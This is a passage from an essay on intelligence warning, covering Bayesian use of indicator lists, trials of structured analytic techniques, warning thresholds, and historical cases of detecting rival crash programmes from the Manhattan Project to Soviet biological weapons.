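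The other forecasts are an imperfect substitute. Across the whole sample, the events happened either about 40 or about 60 per cent of the time, so a typical question was far more evenly balanced than one about an invasion. Governments also rarely work as hard to hide the likely winner of an election as they do to hide a planned attack. And the study left out conditional forecasts, which a president needs when his own actions could provoke or deter the rival.

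Collecting more forecasts does not remove the difficulty, because a thousand forecasts of the same invasion still provide only one test of whether people can foresee invasions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed a forecasting tournament that collected more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 people, but on only 199 events.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on such questions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems in a comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus, which used questions from May to August 2026. Although an AI system can read public sources faster than any analyst, it may still have no information about an order that only five people have seen.

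### Trials of analytic methods

After the attacks of September 2001 and the error over Iraqi weapons, a 2004 law required US intelligence agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", which are set procedures meant to protect analysts from bias. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst lists possible explanations in the columns of a table and evidence in the rows, then marks how consistent each item of evidence is with each explanation. The analyst ranks the explanations by their inconsistencies alone, with the fewest first.

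The rule can give odd results. If four items of evidence strongly support an explanation and one strongly contradicts it, that explanation will rank below another that the same evidence barely supports and only one item mildly contradicts. ACH also includes no step for considering how likely each explanation was to begin with.

*Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) report a randomised trial of ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Trainers taught half of the analysts ACH and told them to use it. All 50 then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from, given each tribe's share of the population and the frequency of 12 traits within it. The best answer under probability theory was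 a 46 per cent chance for the most likely tribe.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Analysts who used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Analysts who chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

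The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, so the trial does not establish that ACH did harm, but it also gives no sign that ACH made the judgments more accurate. The analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which evidence was informative, but their probability estimates were no better. Just five of the 25 followed the instruction to count only the inconsistent evidence.

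Simple arithmetic helped more. Rescaling each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent cut the average error by 35 per cent, and averaging the rescaled answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent. Averaging reduced the error of random guesses by a comparable amount, so much of its benefit came from cancelling out extreme answers. But it also ranked the tribes more accurately, which it could not do for random guesses.

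The captured man in this exercise had taken a truth serum, an advantage that analysts studying a real adversary don't have. They may also have to think of the right explanation before they can put it in a table. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Kristian Gustafson defends structured techniques on different grounds, arguing that they give some protection against hindsight by making analysts write down in advance what they would expect to see. That benefit is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Research on ACH has been scarce. At a workshop described by the National Academies, one participant said he could find six papers on it, compared with many hundreds on eyewitness identification over the same decades.

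Training can at least reduce overconfidence. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials read for about two minutes about the overconfidence of earlier groups before answering. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution, and the trained group still did worse than someone would by always answering 50 per cent. He also cites the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study in which an hour of online training significantly improved the forecasts of people randomly assigned to it.

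### Whether failures are inevitable

Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that intelligence failures are inevitable. He wrote that the evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous and that busy leaders interpret it through beliefs they already hold. He also saw drawbacks in each remedy. Assuming the worst is expensive and produces false alarms, and an official devil's advocate soon becomes a ritual that people ignore. Israel created a devil's advocate office in its military intelligence after the 1973 war, but the office did not prevent Hamas's surprise attack in 2023. Betts expected reforms to bring small improvements and recommended a "tolerance for disaster".

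His argument is convincing if it means that no service will reduce its failures to zero, but it leaves open how often they must happen. The political scientist Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), compared failures with attacks that intelligence had helped to defeat. He found that warning works when it is precise, leaders can act on it, and they are receptive to it. Before most surprise attacks, he wrote, the intelligence was "general and nonspecific". Six months after Pearl Harbor, by contrast, American codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack Midway next, and roughly when. Kimmel's successor, Chester Nimitz, believed them and had his carriers waiting.

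Dahl's conditions are harder to meet for strategic warning. Precise details such as a target and a date often do not exist until shortly before an attack, when leaders have less time to change policy. Receptivity is also hard to measure beforehand, and afterwards leaders may be judged receptive simply because they listened.

The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine partly support his argument. Gustafson and colleagues credit the detail of the American and British intelligence with persuading officials in Washington and London, but much of the same detail failed to persuade officials in Paris, Berlin or Kyiv. Biden tried to make the allies more receptive by sharing and declassifying intelligence unusually quickly. The warnings did not deter Putin or convince every ally, but they strengthened the case in London for sending Ukraine anti-tank missiles, which proved important in its defence.

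## How indicator lists produce warnings and false alarms

Leaders may settle the date and target of an attack only days beforehand, but they usually have to begin preparing earlier. Warning analysts therefore watch for the steps a rival must take before it can act. American agencies began listing these steps for the Soviet Union in about 1948, according to Grabo. Analysts can use the lists to infer a decision that no spy has reported, but the lists also produce many false alarms.

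### From a list to a warning

Grabo uses "indicator" for a step on the list and "indication" for evidence that the rival has taken that step. If the indicator is a call-up of reservists, for example, a report that men in a certain town have received their papers is an indication.

Analysts compile an indicator list from general logic (every army needs ammunition before it attacks), the rival's military doctrine, and its behaviour in earlier crises. For example, they learned much about how the Soviet army mobilised by watching it prepare to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968. They also break broad items into narrow ones so that collectors know what to look for, and may split "mobilisation" into a dozen separate steps.

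Grabo found that collectors in the field, who were all supposed to work from the list, treated it as just another document to keep in the safe. They needed instructions specific to their own city or district, and fewer routine requests. She also wanted them to report where they had looked, because "Mobilization, negative" means little from an attaché who has not been near a reserve depot.

At headquarters, analysts compare the reports with what is normal. Grabo recommended a chronology that records each event under the day it happened, not the day the report arrived, because this order may show that several preparations began in the same week. But analysts often know less about normal conditions than they seem to. Grabo estimated that things are normal about 95 per cent of the time, so an agency with no current information could report every day that nothing unusual was happening and nearly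 always be right.

Someone has to judge how much each indication should change the odds, because adding up the indications is not enough. Grabo wrote that ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even before a major war, a rival may take only a small fraction of the listed steps, and collectors will see only some of those.

### How much one indicator changes the odds

Suppose analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that a state has a hidden weapons programme. They then see an indicator that appears in 80 per cent of states with such a programme and 10 per cent of states without one. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the new odds:

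new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the programme exists ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which here is 80 ÷ 10, or 8. A 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 19, or a chance of about 30 per cent.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 states, 50 have a programme, and 40 of those show the indicator. Of the 950 states without a programme, 95 also show it. So only 40 of the 135 states that show the indicator, or about 30 per cent, have a programme. Many people expect a higher figure because the indicator appears in most states that do have one.

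A second, independent indicator of the same strength multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 64 to 19, or a probability of about 77 per cent. "Independent" means that once analysts know whether a state has a programme, seeing the first indicator does not change the chance of seeing the second.

Failing to see an indicator is also evidence, but its strength depends on how likely collectors were to see the indicator if it were present. If they would certainly have seen the first indicator and did not, the chance of a programme falls from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent. If they would have noticed it one time in ten, the chance falls only to 4.7 per cent. For this reason, Grabo warned analysts against writing "we have no evidence that" when they had little prospect of getting any.

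CIA researchers tried the rule on past crises. Grabo reports that by mid-November 1950 it gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a major Chinese intervention in Korea. In mid-September 1962 it gave odds of more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles in Cuba, and by the end of the first week of October, a week before the U-2 photographed them, the odds were even. These results are encouraging, but people who replay a crisis tend to leave out the irrelevant reports that analysts had to read at the time. Grabo thought that the best-informed analysts in 1950 might have given odds of 5 to 1 in favour of intervention without any formula.

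Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a live test of Bayes' rule. At the end of August 1969, six CIA analysts estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would attack China during September, and their answers ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Each week they gave a new estimate and also judged how likely the week's events would have been with and without a coming attack. No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the probabilities calculated from these judgements with Bayes' rule had been consistently lower than their direct estimates. This is only slight evidence for the method, since any method that lowered everyone's estimate would have done well that month.

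The test was more useful for showing why the analysts disagreed. The analyst who began at 85 per cent had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Beijing as irrelevant, while another thought it a strong sign that there would be no war.

### When two indicators have the same cause

Fisk illustrates how analysts could count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose one analyst lists a Soviet diplomatic attempt to find out how Washington would react to a war with China, and another lists a war-related contact between American and Soviet officials. Both entries refer to the same event, so it should appear once on their shared list and change the odds only once.

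Two indicators can provide overlapping evidence even when they record different events. Suppose the indicators of a hidden programme are unusual electricity use at a remote site and heavy lorry traffic to it. Each has a likelihood ratio of 8 on its own, but an ordinary chemical plant would cause both. Among states that show the first indicator, the second appears in 90 per cent of those with a programme and 80 per cent of those without. The second indicator's likelihood ratio is then only 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1.

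| Evidence (invented figures) | Chance of a programme |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| First indicator | 30% |
| First indicator and an independent second one | 77% |
| First indicator and a second one with the same cause | 32% |
| The first indicator reported twice | 30% |

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives an example from the last days of a crisis. A large state has threatened its small neighbour for weeks and put its forces on alert. Analysts believe that it will either invade or apply every pressure short of invasion. It then moves troops to the border, which it would do in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The troop movement should therefore hardly change the analysts' minds unless they have already found a way to tell an invasion from a bluff, even though critics will later call it an obvious warning.

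### Where to set the threshold

Bayes' rule gives a probability, but it does not show how high the probability must be before analysts sound an alarm. That depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. If a timely warning would prevent the harm, it is worth giving when the probability exceeds:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a hidden programme is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for a warning is a 10 per cent probability that the programme exists, and the first indicator is enough to reach it. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, and analysts should wait for a second independent indicator.

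With the same 1,000 states and two independent indicators, a stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but more misses:

| Rule | Programmes caught, of 50 | Programmes missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn if either indicator appears | 48 | 2 | about 180 | 21% |
| Warn only if both appear | 32 | 18 | about 10 | 77% |

The looser rule is better only if a miss is more than about 11 times as harmful as a false alarm. Analysts cannot remove this trade-off by analyzing the same two indicators better; they would need more informative evidence.

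A government can set different warning thresholds for different responses. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, treats warning as a way to prompt and enable an informed response, and some responses cost far more than others. A 5 per cent chance may justify another satellite photograph but not a mobilisation.

Analysts' incentives can push the threshold for warning too high. Grabo observed that an analyst who fails to predict an event can always say the evidence was insufficient, while one who predicts an event that never happens is plainly wrong. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, she asked a capable senior officer why the agencies had not called it probable, and he said it was fear of being wrong.

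After failing to warn of one attack, officials can set the threshold for the next warning too low. Officials who had missed the signs that the Soviet Union would invade Czechoslovakia began to worry that it would invade Romania next, although there was almost no evidence of a build-up on the Romanian border. One senior official told colleagues that they should have assumed the worst about Czechoslovakia and must now do so about Romania.

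Kent objected that readers of worst-case estimates either stop listening or become frightened, and his objection applies here too. He also warned against the opposite evasion of listing several things the rival might do without choosing among them. Neither kind of estimate gives a probability, so neither helps a government decide which dangers to spend money on.

His argument is a sound guide to stating probabilities, but it doesn't justify ignoring unlikely disasters. Grabo pointed out that a warning's importance depends on the possible consequences as well as the odds.

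Grabo wanted warning analysts to consider the worst case when deciding what deserved their attention. She thought they should keep an odd report on file until they had a satisfactory innocent explanation, but not rush to their superiors each time. She added that analysts who knew the facts well had sometimes calmed an alarm that rumours had started.

### Why repeated alarms dull the response

Under the looser rule in the table, about four warnings in five are false, so people who receive the warnings will learn to wait for more evidence. This is reasonable up to a point, since each false alarm adds evidence about how often the indicator appears without a threat. If the first indicator turned out to appear in 40 per cent of innocent cases instead of 10, its likelihood ratio would be 2, and it would raise a 5 per cent chance of a threat only to about 10 per cent.

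Israeli officers discounted a warning sign in this way on the night before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Hamas fighters had begun activating 45 Israeli SIM cards in their phones on the evening of 5 October. According to Michigan Public, Shin Bet's inquiry found that agents dismissed this because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) also says that earlier activations had turned out to be training exercises, but it reports that this time there were far more cards over a wider area. If the newspaper is right, the officers should have asked how often that many cards had been activated at once, rather than how often any cards had been activated.

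At 3:03 a.m. Shin Bet told the other security branches that the card activations and other signs "could point to Hamas offensive activity", and a small force went south. Putting the border garrisons on full alert for one night would have been a small burden, so even a low probability of attack should have justified it.

### How a list can fail

A rival may skip a step or take it at an unexpected time. Soviet commanders compressed their preparations into a few days before they crushed the Hungarian revolt of 1956, but sent some of the invading units to the Czechoslovak border in early May 1968, months before the August invasion. American agencies once sorted their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range. Grabo says they eventually dropped the distinction from most lists because such cases made it misleading.

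The rival may also take a step without anyone seeing it. In 1962 the Soviet Union assembled thousands of troops and whole missile regiments to send to Cuba. Grabo recalled that not even a rumour of their movement inside the country reached the West. Americans noticed something unusual only because the force then had to travel by ship.

Analysts can also watch for the wrong action. In the summer of 1961 they expected East Germany to stop the flow of refugees by closing the border between its own territory and Berlin. On 13 August it closed the border inside the city instead. Grabo often complained that people ignored indications, but she thought analysts had examined these carefully and that the available evidence had pointed to the border around Berlin.

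Some steps on an indicator list can have innocent purposes. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American analysts saw "Samarra-type" tanker trucks at suspect sites and relied heavily on them as a sign that Iraq was making chemical weapons again. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq, reported that investigators found no substantial chemical stockpiles and no credible indications that production had resumed after 1991.

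Collectors may also find more of something because they are looking harder. OnTheIssues quotes the commission's finding that the apparent rise in activity at the Iraqi sites may have come from more frequent photography. If trucks visit a site one day in ten, a satellite will catch them about once in 10 days of photographs and about four times in 40. Analysts can avoid this error by counting sightings per photograph. The error is harder to correct when collectors know which answer their superiors want, as the KGB's London station did during RYAN.

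Finally, an alarm can change what the rival does. If a false alarm leads a state to raise its forces' readiness, that step is probably on the rival's own list of indicators. If the rival then raises its readiness too, the first state takes this as confirmation of its suspicion, even though it caused the reaction. The same can happen with secret weapons programmes. A state that wrongly believes it is behind may start one, which gives its rival a real reason to do the same.

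Public warnings can also make a hostile act less likely, which complicates their use as indicators. Zlotnick imagined an analyst who treated Kennedy's public warnings about missiles in Cuba as an indicator. Kennedy hoped the warnings would discourage Moscow from sending missiles, but a mechanical use of Bayes' rule would raise the odds of a deployment, because a president is more likely to issue such warnings if missiles are on their way. Zlotnick advised analysts to judge directly how such evidence would affect the rival's decision.

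### Which indicators are worth watching

When Grabo assessed a military preparation, she wanted to know how often it had occurred in peacetime, including in crises that ended without war. The arithmetic supports her emphasis on rarity. If the first indicator of a hidden programme appears in 80 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of innocent ones, it raises the chance of a programme from 5 per cent to 30 per cent. Increasing the 80 per cent to 100 would raise that result only to 34 per cent, but reducing the 10 per cent to 1 would raise it to 81 per cent.

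A useful indicator should also be a step the rival cannot skip. If every real programme needs a certain kind of plant, and collectors can be sure that none exists, they can rule out a programme.

An indicator should also require a large sacrifice to fake. A government can order a threatening speech without giving anything up, but taking lorries away from the harvest does serious damage to its economy. The sacrifice has to be larger than a bluffer would accept. The German army on Stalin's border was hard to interpret because Germany might have been willing to put it there as a bluff.

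Earliness is the hardest quality to combine with these. Grabo listed steps that almost never occur except before a war, such as full national mobilisation and the release of nuclear weapons to commanders, but a rival can leave many of these until late. A large submarine fleet takes years to build and is easy to see, but it is such weak evidence of any particular war that the agencies dropped preparations of this kind from their lists. Analysts looking for a secret weapons programme, or for a race for AGI, will probably have to start with early, ambiguous indicators and use them to decide where to look for rarer ones.

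## Detecting a crash weapons or technology programme

A crash programme is a state effort to obtain a technology as fast as possible, with priority over cost and other goals. To recognise a rival's crash programme, analysts have to discover that the work exists, what it is for, and how much the rival's leaders are willing to give up for it. Priority is especially hard to observe, because a factory can look much the same whether it is a leader's main concern or one of dozens of projects. During the Second World War, the Western Allies feared that Germany had a crash programme for an atomic bomb, but it did not. Soviet spies learned early of the American crash programme.

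### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler knew how capable their former colleagues were. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt approved an American programme on 9 October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year.

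According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, Germany decided against a comparable effort in June 1942 because armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labour and raw materials. Speer and the army had more to do with the decision than Hitler, to whom the essay attributes it. The army had already given up control of the research, and Speer kept funding a small reactor project, so there was no dramatic cancellation.

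This made the decision hard to detect. German physicists still worked on uranium and still wanted heavy water, which is used in some reactors, from a plant in occupied Norway. Both facts were consistent with either a bomb programme or modest research. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which forms inside a reactor. The Allies knew from their own project that making enough of either took enormous plants, and they found none in Germany.

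By January 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was not doing large-scale work on an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and much of its intelligence, would not rely on this conclusion. The Americans became confident of it only in November 1944, when a team of scientists and soldiers captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. In a remark quoted by War on the Rocks, the team's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, suggested that spies had not settled the question sooner because they rarely had advanced training in physics.

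The correction therefore took about a year and a half in London and nearly two and a half years in Washington. Groves's caution was defensible, since wrongly dismissing a German bomb could have lost the war. But the correct information changed little when it arrived. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany had no bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the bomb was nearly finished, and its makers could expect it to be used against Japan.

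### How Moscow learned of the American project

Soviet spies in Britain reported on Allied bomb research in the autumn of 1941, at about the time Roosevelt made his decision. Beria suspected that the reports were disinformation. Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist in the Soviet air force, found evidence of the research without using secret sources. Early in 1942 he looked through foreign physics journals in a library in Voronezh, partly to see whether anyone had responded to a discovery of his own. He noticed that British and American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and in April he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

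American physicists had been withholding papers on fission since 1940 to keep them from the Germans. One physicist might stop publishing for many reasons, such as a move to radar work, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for nearly everyone to drop the most exciting subject in the field at once. Anyone who noticed the missing papers could therefore infer that the research was important, even without knowing its details.

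Stalin approved only a small atomic project in September 1942, when German troops were fighting in Stalingrad. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before the Americans tested one in July 1945. But Stalin ordered a crash programme only on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. His intelligence services had given him years of warning, and it is still unclear whether he doubted their reports or could not spare the resources.

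### The Soviet bomb

American officials assumed that the Soviet Union would want a bomb and disagreed mainly about how long it would take to build one. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recounts forecasts that it would succeed in 1953, in 20 years or never, and traces them to a belief that Soviet industry was too weak for the task. The CIA's forecasts became more precise but less accurate over time. Most of its forecasts below come from Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

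| Date of the judgment | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, three weeks before the CIA issued its last forecast of when that would happen. On 9 September, before that forecast, the CIA's director had given Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, with an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, blames the late forecast on the CIA estimators' detachment from scientific intelligence.

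The analysts thought a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviets back. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, some of it more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. The analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys. They had no direct evidence of the usable deposits that the Soviets were mining in the Urals by 1946.

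But American agents had found good evidence of a large programme. From early 1947 a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which can separate uranium metal from its ore. The entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Steury thinks so much calcium of such purity could only have been for a nuclear programme. A source at the works also supplied papers showing three rail cars of the calcium bound for a uranium plant near Moscow.

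The calcium shipments implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts calculated from them that the Soviets appeared to be building two plutonium reactors, but wrote that a project of this size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves" of ore. They trusted the reserve estimate, which covered only uranium found before the war. The calcium was the better indicator by the standards of rarity and cost that Grabo applied to military preparations.

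Steury also criticises the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, because it made no allowance for espionage or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. The criticism seems too strong. The first American reactor started in December 1942, and the first test came 31 months later. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had just reached the reactor stage, added 31 months, and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date. The first Soviet reactor had actually started on 25 December 1946, and counting from that date gives early August 1949, three weeks before the actual test. Some of this agreement is luck, since Weapons and Warfare reports that trouble with a plutonium reactor delayed the Soviet test by 18 months. But the forecast of 1953 came from the belief about uranium, and the American timetable alone would have been much closer.

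By July 1949 the Americans had better evidence but still misread it. In a covering note to that month's estimate, which the National Security Archive has published, a State Department official described "definite proof" of a large heavy-water programme and signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium. He reasoned that if the Soviets were using only heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium before mid-1951, though he allowed that they might have built the extraction plant before they had anything to extract. He had not heard even a low-grade rumour of reactor-grade graphite, the main alternative to heavy water. In fact, the Soviets had been running a large graphite reactor for about a year, and it made the plutonium for their first bomb.

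Steury suggests several reasons for the failure. Most of the analysts were scientists, who may have been more comfortable with survey data than with agents' reports. Their office was also preoccupied with Berlin and with Soviet intentions in general, and none of its roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. As late as July 1950, four months after a British court convicted Fuchs, the office still did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project.

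The historian Vince Houghton has a different explanation. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, he argues that American nuclear intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and failed against the Soviet Union because nobody did. Under central control, someone might well have had to reconcile the evidence on calcium with the evidence on uranium. But the two targets were also very different, since Allied armies were overrunning Germany and could seize its physicists and their papers.

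### China, Iraq and the wrong route to a bomb

In January 1955, China's leaders decided to build a nuclear bomb. American analysts understood fairly well that they wanted one. *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, the supplement to a study of US estimates, scores 13 of 15 testable judgments about Chinese nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966 as correct. In December 1960, US intelligence agencies expected China's first test in 1963, or possibly a year earlier or later.

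In another special estimate, in August 1964, the agencies said new photographs had convinced them that a site at Lop Nor, in western China, was for nuclear tests and could be ready in about two months. They still thought China would probably not test until after the end of the year, because they expected it to use plutonium and did not think its one suspected reactor could have produced enough. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October, and the debris showed that it had used enriched uranium, from a plant that American analysts had photographed but thought was not yet working.

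The analysts supposed that the test site at Lop Nor was ahead of the rest of the programme, much as the State Department official had supposed about the Soviet extraction plant. They could have treated the preparations as evidence that China had enough material, since a government has little reason to ready a test site long before it has something to test. Dean Rusk was less committed to the analysts' view, and on 29 September he said publicly that China might test a bomb in the near future. The photographs still gave Washington several weeks' notice, which it did not get before India's tests in 1998.

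Iraqi scientists began a secret uranium enrichment programme after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981. Western agencies knew during the 1980s that Iraq was trying to buy parts for centrifuges, the usual enrichment machines. They did not know that Iraq's main effort used calutrons, large electromagnets that the Americans had used during the Manhattan Project and later abandoned as wasteful. Iraq made many of the parts itself, so there was less foreign trade to trace. At the main site, Tarmiya, the builders buried the power cables and left out the security fence that photographic interpreters would normally look for.

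Aircraft bombed the Iraqi site at Tarmiya during the 1991 Gulf War before anyone outside Iraq understood its purpose. That spring, a defector described Iraq's calutrons, which are machines for enriching uranium, and in June UN inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks carrying them away. American planners had begun the war with two nuclear targets, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty nuclear sites. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, includes Iraq among the discoveries whose seriousness surprised both observers and analysts.

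Inspectors learned of Iraq's real crash programme even later. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam's government ordered its scientists to take uranium fuel that was under international inspection and make a single bomb from it within months, but the Gulf War interrupted the plan. American analysts had considered such a plan possible at the time, but Iraq admitted it only in August 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected.

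In all three countries, analysts followed the route to a bomb that they could see or that seemed most sensible, but the programme succeeded or came closest by a different route. Analysts can't infer from a state's desire for a bomb which bottleneck will hold it back, and they need to know this to forecast when it will have one.

### Missiles and the Moon

The opposite error is to assume that a rival is making an all-out effort when it has chosen not to. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, more than a year before the first successful American test, and Khrushchev boasted of turning them out "like sausages". American estimators expected the Soviets to have several hundred by about 1960. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 against a large build-up. British estimators, working from much the same raw intelligence, came closer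 to the truth.

American agencies corrected the mistake in 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. Their September estimate was 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, remembered learning that the Soviets had four missiles. He reasoned that they could have built many more and had not tried, which contradicted the belief at RAND that they wanted the ability to disarm the United States. Meanwhile, the United States had been building up its own missiles to close a gap that did not exist.

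American estimators made nearly the reverse mistake about the Moon. Kennedy committed the United States to a landing in May 1961. Soviet leaders did not approve their own until August 1964, with a target of 1967 or 1968, early enough to beat the Americans. Satellites photographed an enormous launch complex under construction in Kazakhstan, so analysts knew a very large rocket was coming. In March 1967 the US agencies expected the Soviets to attempt a landing in 1970 or 1971, and in April 1968 they moved this to late 1971 or 1972. They also judged that the Soviets did not intend the landing to compete with Apollo.

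They were right that the Soviets were well behind. The Soviet moon rocket failed on its first flight in February 1969 and destroyed its launch pad on the second, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. But they seem to have inferred the Soviets' aims from the programme's slow pace. Soviet leaders had decided to race, then started late, spent too little and let rival designers quarrel over the work. Moscow later denied that it had been racing, and admitted the programme only in 1989. The forecast of the date was more useful for planning Apollo, and it was roughly correct. The judgment about Soviet aims would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether Soviet leaders would respond to an American challenge.

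### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, but at about the same time its leaders approved a large secret expansion of their own programme. It came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes under an organisation called Biopreparat.

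*Are you really in a race?* attributes the expansion at least partly to a mistake, since Soviet officials believed that the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat on the treaty. If so, they were racing against a programme that Nixon had closed. The claim that the Americans would cheat was also a convenient argument for scientists and officers who wanted the money, so it is hard to say how much of the decision the belief explains.

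American satellites had photographed suspicious Soviet plants by the mid-1970s, but the photographs could not show whether the plants grew bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, because the two kinds of plant look much alike. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980, and Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten infected meat. Some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible for years.

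Western governments had suspected Soviet cheating for more than a decade, but they learned how large and modern the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He could tell them what people inside the buildings were doing and why. By then the programme was about 17 years old and had produced usable weapons.

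### Scoring the nuclear record

Several scholars have tried to score the nuclear record systematically, and they disagree even about which way the errors usually run.

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied US intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. In the abstract of an early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), they reported that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, cites Montgomery's 2010 count, in which the United States had overestimated nine of the 16, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery and Mount published a later version as a journal article in 2014. They blamed the errors mostly on existing policy towards a country, which they said often distorted what analysts concluded about it.

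Later events undercut one of Montgomery's examples. He argued in 2010 that warnings about uranium enrichment in North Korea had become more ominous as relations worsened, and that the evidence for a developed programme was dubious. That November, the North Koreans showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant. The analysts may still have exaggerated what North Korea had in 2002, but the case shows that a count of overestimates can depend heavily on when it is made.

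Alex Bollfrass, a scholar of nuclear security, compared American, British and German intelligence during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European estimates were wrong in half of cases. He also reported that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, and called the 2003 error about Iraq a major exception.

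The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies count different things. Montgomery and Mount gave one verdict for each country that had tried to get a bomb. Bollfrass scored individual estimates, probably including many easy ones about countries that were not seeking a bomb. An intelligence service could overestimate half a dozen countries for a few years each and still get the great majority of its estimates right. The difference in counting does not explain why the errors in one study are mostly overestimates and those in the other mostly underestimates. Some of that must come from how the scholars judged what a programme had achieved at a given date.

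*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) deals with intentions rather than progress. It covers close to 200 testable judgments from national estimates between 1957 and 1966 about whether particular countries meant to acquire nuclear weapons, and finds that nearly 80 per cent were correct. The average hides a large change:

| Year of the estimate | Testable judgments | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 18 | 39% |
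| 1958 | 25 | 56% |
| 1960 | 36 | 92% |
| 1961 | 32 | 81% |
| 1963 | 27 | 85% |

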